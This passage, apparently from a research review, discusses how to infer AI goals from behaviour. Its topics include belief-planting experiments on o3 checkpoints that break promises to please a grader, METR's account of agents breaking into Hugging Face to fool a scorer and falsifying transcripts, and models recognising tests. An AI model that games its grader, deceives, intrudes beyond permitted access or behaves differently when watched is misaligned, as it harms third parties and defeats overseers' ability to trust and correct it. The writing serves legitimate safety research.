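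The simplest test would be to write in the prompt that the grader prefers one thing and the users another, but capable models can tell what is being tested. In one example the researchers selected, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote code in the users' preferred style. In another, a different model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The researchers therefore put the beliefs into the model's weights by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that presented each party's preferences as fact. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply copy a described behaviour.

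A first version, which described one party at a time, failed. Models reasoned that if one authority wanted a certain style, the others probably wanted it too. The final method trains two copies of the model on opposite conflicts. In one copy's documents, for instance, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The score is

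rate of double quotes (grader wants them, users don't) − rate of double quotes (users want them, grader doesn't).

If the first copy uses double quotes 90% of the time and the second 30%, the model leans towards the grader. If the figures are reversed, it leans towards users. If they are equal, neither party's wishes made a difference. The researchers report most results in log-odds to make common and rare habits easier to compare.

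To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suggest that training had not fully overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader. The scores had moved towards users, which supports this explanation, but the researchers arrived at the explanation after seeing the result. Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on software tests provided a more independent check. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's impression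 that gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint 36 times, once for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the average leaning towards the grader increased from early to late training. Leanings in conflicts between the other authorities (users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law) changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to all authorities. The increase was clear on short programming tasks and mixed on some longer ones.

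Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. A model loyal to its developers would have shown the opposite pattern. The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before any fine-tuning, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing had little effect, and most of the difference came from learning that it rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar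 result.

This design gives the best evidence in this section that a goal guides behaviour, because it changes a belief and observes the effect. It resembles Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system acts differently when its actions have different consequences. It assumes that the fine-tuning changed the intended beliefs and little else. The researchers had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked, and they warn that a result of zero on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents were poor. The test also compares only the parties on the list, so some other authority might have influenced o3 more. It can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases graders to protect another goal.

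The evidence for a trend comes from a single run of an older model, though the paper cites related signs in newer ones. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

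### Varied training

Developers train models on many kinds of tasks partly to teach them general skills. The forum post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning also makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such hypotheses.

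Training in more varied environments plausibly favors reward-seeking over local tricks. If 10,000 training attempts all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward 10,000 times. If they are spread over 1,000 environments, each local trick can earn reward only ten times, but working out what the grader rewards can help in every attempt. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant even when it started out very rare. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplied the variety needed by about the same factor.

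The o3 experiment does not test this hypothesis, because it followed one run and did not compare varied training with narrow training. Variety also helps any other strategy that works across many tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training would favour about equally. Doing what the developers intend also works across many tasks, as long as graders reward it, so variety could strengthen good motives as well as bad ones. The outcome may depend on how often the graders are wrong.

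### What consistent mistakes reveal

A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would tend to make the same mistakes every time, so a tester might look for goals in its errors. Hägele and colleagues split errors into consistent bias and random variance, but measuring bias requires a correct answer to compare against. Open-ended safety questions have no correct answer, so on those they could measure how much a model's answers varied but not whether the answers consistently favoured a goal.

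In their most direct experiment on goal pursuit, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the networks got better at aiming for the right point faster than they got better at reaching it reliably. But the researchers had built the goal into the training examples, so the result concerns how well a network pursues a known goal.

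The o3 results show why splitting error into bias and variance can't identify an unknown goal. If a model fails a pass-or-fail task with probability *p*, its squared error is *p*, of which *p*² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance. Error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is therefore 1 − *p*. We can apply this to o3 by counting keeping the promise as the correct answer and treating the runs as repeated attempts at one task. The late checkpoint then has an error-incoherence of 13% if it believes that its grader rewards finishing and 91% if it believes that its grader rewards honesty. Its failures look systematic in the first case and almost random in the second, although in both it tends to do what it believes the grader rewards.

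Hägele and colleagues allow for such goals. They expect consistent errors to dominate in capable models if the training objective differs from what developers intended, though they believe their own tasks were largely free of this problem. They also found that averaging several answers reduces variance (random error) but leaves bias (consistent error) unchanged, so a system that became good at correcting its random errors would still make the consistent ones.

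### Inferring motives from records

Investigators sometimes have to infer a goal after an incident. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) differs on their main motive. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

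The records show that the agents already knew how to produce the answer to any task. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked out this method within hours of making contact with one another. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they didn't simply submit these answers. They called agents that had seen such an answer "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at it. They then spent most of their joint effort looking for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the break-in. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

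This reasoning is persuasive because it compares what the agents wrote with what they did. An agent that wanted only an answer could have stopped once it had one. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained their answers, when they could have passed by submitting them. Their behaviour followed what they believed about the scorer, as the late o3 checkpoint's did. But nobody ran a second group of agents with the opposite belief, so METR could not test whether changing the belief would change the behaviour.

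The agents may have had different motives. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gain information for the group, which seems odd for an agent that cared only about its own score. Those that thought they were already "poisoned" may have felt they had little to lose. A commenter on the forum page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes a passage about an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part.

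The inference also depends on the records being accurate and the agents' reasoning reflecting why they acted. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that no unmarked removal was important to its conclusions, but the commenter criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The records can't show how the motive arose, and METR has urged companies to investigate how training and deployment produce such motives.

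### Do the designs agree?

The o3 experiment and METR's investigation, conducted by different researchers using different kinds of evidence, both found OpenAI models whose behaviour depended on what they believed about the process that scored them. Neither measures how common the motive is, since one used checkpoints without safety training and the other examined agents that had joined an unusual incident.

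Hägele and colleagues forecast that failures will mostly be inconsistent, which conflicts with this less than it seems to. Their tasks gave models little reason to distinguish what the grader rewards from what the developers want, whereas the experiments with o3 deliberately separated the two. Most errors on ordinary questions could be random while the rarer errors caused by a flawed grader are systematic.

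Stated choices and actions are harder to reconcile. In the prompts that GPT-5.5 recognised as a test, siding with users could have reflected either loyalty to them or a wish to satisfy the grader. The forced choices in *Utility Engineering* have the same weakness. A model could consistently rank its users' satisfaction above a high score because it expects that ranking to please the questioner.

Inferring a reward from a model's outputs doesn't rely on what the model says about itself, but more than one reward can fit the same outputs. If the same outputs would please both the grader and users in every example, a reward for pleasing the grader will fit as well as a reward for pleasing users. A tester could compare this method fairly with forced choices by using both on the three versions of gpt-oss-120b with known loyalties and checking which one identifies the right party. The studies described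 here used different models and looked for different goals, so they can't show how often a model's stated preferences match the goals it acts on.

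## What behaviour can reveal in principle

When a system's ordinary behaviour doesn't show which of two goals it has, a tester can learn more by changing the situation. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much more the tester can learn if the system always acts optimally.

### Choosing the environments

In their example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to square x from every starting point. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, slightly less than x. Both reward functions fit the behaviour perfectly. The experimenter then moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y. If the agent can stay on either square and values no others, then at γ = 0.9 this choice shows that y is worth at least 0.9^7 (about 48%) as much as x.

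An experimenter who can decide where every action leads can recover the whole reward function. The first experiments pair up the states and let the agent stay in one or switch to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar series finds the worst. In each remaining state *s*, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. At the α where the agent is indifferent,

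R(s) = α·R_min + (1 − α)·R_max.

One experiment can test all the states at once and halve the possible range of every α. For 1,000 states and a precision of 1%, about 27 experiments are enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

Two ambiguities remain. The first is that the units of the reward are arbitrary, which is harmless. The second is that an agent that values all states equally may do anything, including exactly what an agent that values cheese would do, so no experiment can rule out indifference. Tests based on probability handle this better, because an indifferent agent that chose at random would rarely keep up the pattern for long.

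Amin and Singh also considered an experimenter who can change a ten-by-ten grid only by building walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. They recommend choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and prove that this takes only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

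Someone testing a language model has similarly limited control. They can easily change the model's files, tools and instructions, but they would struggle to offer it a believable 30% chance of any outcome it might care about. They also have to assume that the model's goal stays the same from one experiment to the next. The o3 study used the same idea with two environments, giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader wanted.

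### A wrong rule for how goals produce behaviour

Real systems are not perfectly optimal, so a tester needs a rule for how a goal leads to actions, including mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how wrong this rule can be before the inferred goal is wrong too. They counted an inferred reward function as correct if it had the same optimal policies as the true one or, under a stricter standard, if it ranked all policies in the same order.

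| Assumed rule | Errors it tolerates under the weaker standard | Errors it tolerates under the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | None | Fails even if the rule is right |
| Boltzmann rationality: better actions are exponentially more likely | Any, as long as the agent takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Wrong temperature only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong weight on randomness only |

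*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result for causal entropy, the rule MEG uses. MEG's adjustable β accounts for the one kind of error that the rule tolerates, but not for others, such as the random moves in CliffWorld.

Under all three rules, a tester who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong reward function. Suppose a reward function gives a robot 900 for stepping onto a certain square and takes away 1,000 one step later, when it leaves. At γ = 0.9, the discounted penalty is 900 on arrival, which cancels the reward. A tester who assumes γ = 0.9 therefore cannot distinguish this reward function from one without the reward and penalty. But at γ = 0.91 the visit has a net value of −10, which could outweigh everything else the robot values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement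 Learning to Misspecification*, prove that the inferred reward can be badly wrong however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one. The same is true of small mistakes about how the environment works.

Small errors in the observed policy can matter just as much. A mouse that approaches cheese 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference to one that approaches it 49.9% of the time, but a tester would need nearly a million runs to estimate either rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

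These are worst cases. A mouse that approaches the cheese 99% of the time leaves little doubt about its preference, and few real goals contain huge rewards that cancel out. Considering only a limited set of reward functions may also rule out the troublesome alternatives. For example, if only one transition carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But the tester has to know that the set contains the true reward function. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which shows that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both an agent's reward function and its decision rule from the same behaviour.

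### A known goal and unknown beliefs

A tester who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict what the system will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a system acts as if it had a world model (a set of beliefs about what causes what) and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are accurate in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer sees the decisions and their results, but not the world model.

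In the paper's main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and blood pressure is either 0 or 1.

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Healthy after A | Healthy after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the AI prescribes B. Suppose new patients also take a drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. The paper gives two world models that both reproduce the table exactly. Under one, B would work for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%. Under the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. An observer who has only watched the AI can't tell which model it has, or therefore which treatment it will prescribe.

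The observer can still put limits on the AI's preference. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already 1, B helped all of them and A helped half, which gives B an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The remaining 60% might all do better with A or all do better with B. The advantage that the AI sees in B therefore lies between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. For this kind of change, the lower limit is

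P(new condition, healthy after B) − P(new condition, healthy after A) − P(condition absent),

where all three probabilities come from the original environment. The observer can rule out A only if this number is above zero. Since the first two terms can differ by no more than the share of cases in which the condition already held, that share must be over half. Bellot and colleagues prove that the limit is exact: if it is not above zero, some world model that fits all the observations favours A.

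The limits depend on the assumptions. Each number below is the lowest advantage that the AI might assign to one treatment over the other, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| What the observer knows or assumes | B over A | A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, known goal, blood pressure set to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
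| The AI has its own measure of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient is healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, of whom 90% have a blood pressure of 1, for reasons unknown | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, no amount of past behaviour helps. The limits also widen if the AI only roughly maximizes its utility. They narrow if the observer has watched the AI in several environments, or knows that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and health once some third variable is taken into account.

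Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can never establish from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions treat two groups of people equally, in the sense that a person would have fared the same as a member of the other group.

The limits allow for every world model that fits the data, however strange. A tester with good reason to think some models more likely than others could make better predictions, though without a guarantee. The result means that two systems with the same goal and the same record of past behaviour can act in opposite ways in a new situation, so a change in behaviour does not prove a different goal.

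### One early choice

MEG has a further weakness when circumstances change, because it counts only the situations that a policy reaches. Suppose a mouse first chooses between two wings of a maze and then makes 20 left-or-right choices, each with a visible crumb of cheese on one side. In the right wing it always takes the crumb, but in the left wing it picks a side at random. Its MEG for collecting crumbs is 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9 nats, if it starts by going right, and 0 if it starts by going left. These two policies differ only in the first choice, yet with more of these crumb choices the gap in MEG could be arbitrarily large.

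A tester can remove this difference by testing each mouse in both wings. Both mice then score 13.9 in the right wing and 0 in the left. This also reveals that the mice's interest in crumbs depends on where they are, which neither original score showed. But to combine the results into one number, the tester has to decide how much weight to give each wing.

Interventions can also expose a goal that predicts behaviour only by coincidence. If the cheese crumbs are always on the brighter side, a mouse that seeks light will get the maximum score for seeking cheese until someone moves the lamps. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, would still predict behaviour after such changes. A system may have mistaken beliefs about its new situation, so the tester should let it learn about the change before scoring it.

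### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such refinement would make the measurement objective, because a behavioural test needs a precise goal and any goal can be made more precise. For example, winning a tennis match is a different goal from winning it in under an hour. Similarly, saying that a mouse wants to obtain cheese leaves open whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. Each added condition creates another goal to distinguish from the first, and the tester has to choose where to stop.

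They argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem. Two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different internal states, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may learn to find cheese while representing only "something yellow". They cite research on mice in which brain cells tracked progress through a task rather than the goal itself, so there may be no representation of a goal for a probe to find.

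They support this with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models. A linear network computes one weighted sum however many layers it has, so multiplying its layers together would have given the classifiers a much more informative input than the raw weights. Probes of language models also usually read activations rather than weights, and activations can carry usable information about preferences, as Gemma's preference vector did.

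A follower of Dennett can accept most of the philosophical argument, because Dennett does not treat a goal as a hidden object inside the system. The observer chooses the goal, the variables and the environment, but not the result. For example, anyone who measures how well "it wants the cheese" predicts the 80% mouse's behaviour will get 0.19 nats. Similarly, a weather forecaster's record depends on which questions people ask, but anyone can check how many answers were correct.

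This reply justifies comparing two systems on the same test, or one system before and after training, but not saying that a model is or isn't goal-directed without naming the test. It also implies that a score valued for its predictions should predict behaviour the tester has not already seen, which existing scores have yet to do. People worried about safety mostly care about new situations, where Bellot and colleagues' limits apply. Realistic simulation, the alternative Rajcic and Søgaard prefer, has the same difficulty. They concede that the ways people use AI keep changing, so a simulation that is realistic today may not stay realistic.

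### Models that recognise a test

A simulation is also uninformative if the system behaves differently when it knows it is in one. A model might do what evaluators want during tests and pursue another goal the rest of the time. The tester would then see only the part of its policy that applies during tests. In the formula for the treatments, the condition "this is not a test" has never occurred, so the lower limit is −1 and the observations rule nothing out. This problem does not arise if the model can't tell tests from real use.

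Recent models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. One flaw in the measure is that all the models tended to classify conversations written by Claude as real use, which the researchers had to correct for. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar ability in the activations of all six models it examined, where a linear probe separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7.

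A model that can tell whether it is being tested when asked may not think about it unprompted, and in some settings models rarely mention it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very low rates, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, supports that warning with internal evidence. The model's activations showed that it considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. Low rates in written reasoning are therefore not good evidence that a model mistook a test for real use.

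Researchers agree less on how much this awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. But these comparisons cover only the awareness that researchers can detect. Li and colleagues also point out that a model that recognises a test may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it knows that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

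Researchers with access to a model's activations can intervene on its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They knew how the model behaved with real users because they had trained it to behave that way, but someone testing an ordinary model would have nothing to check the adjusted behaviour against. Outside evaluators often can't make such adjustments. One declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.
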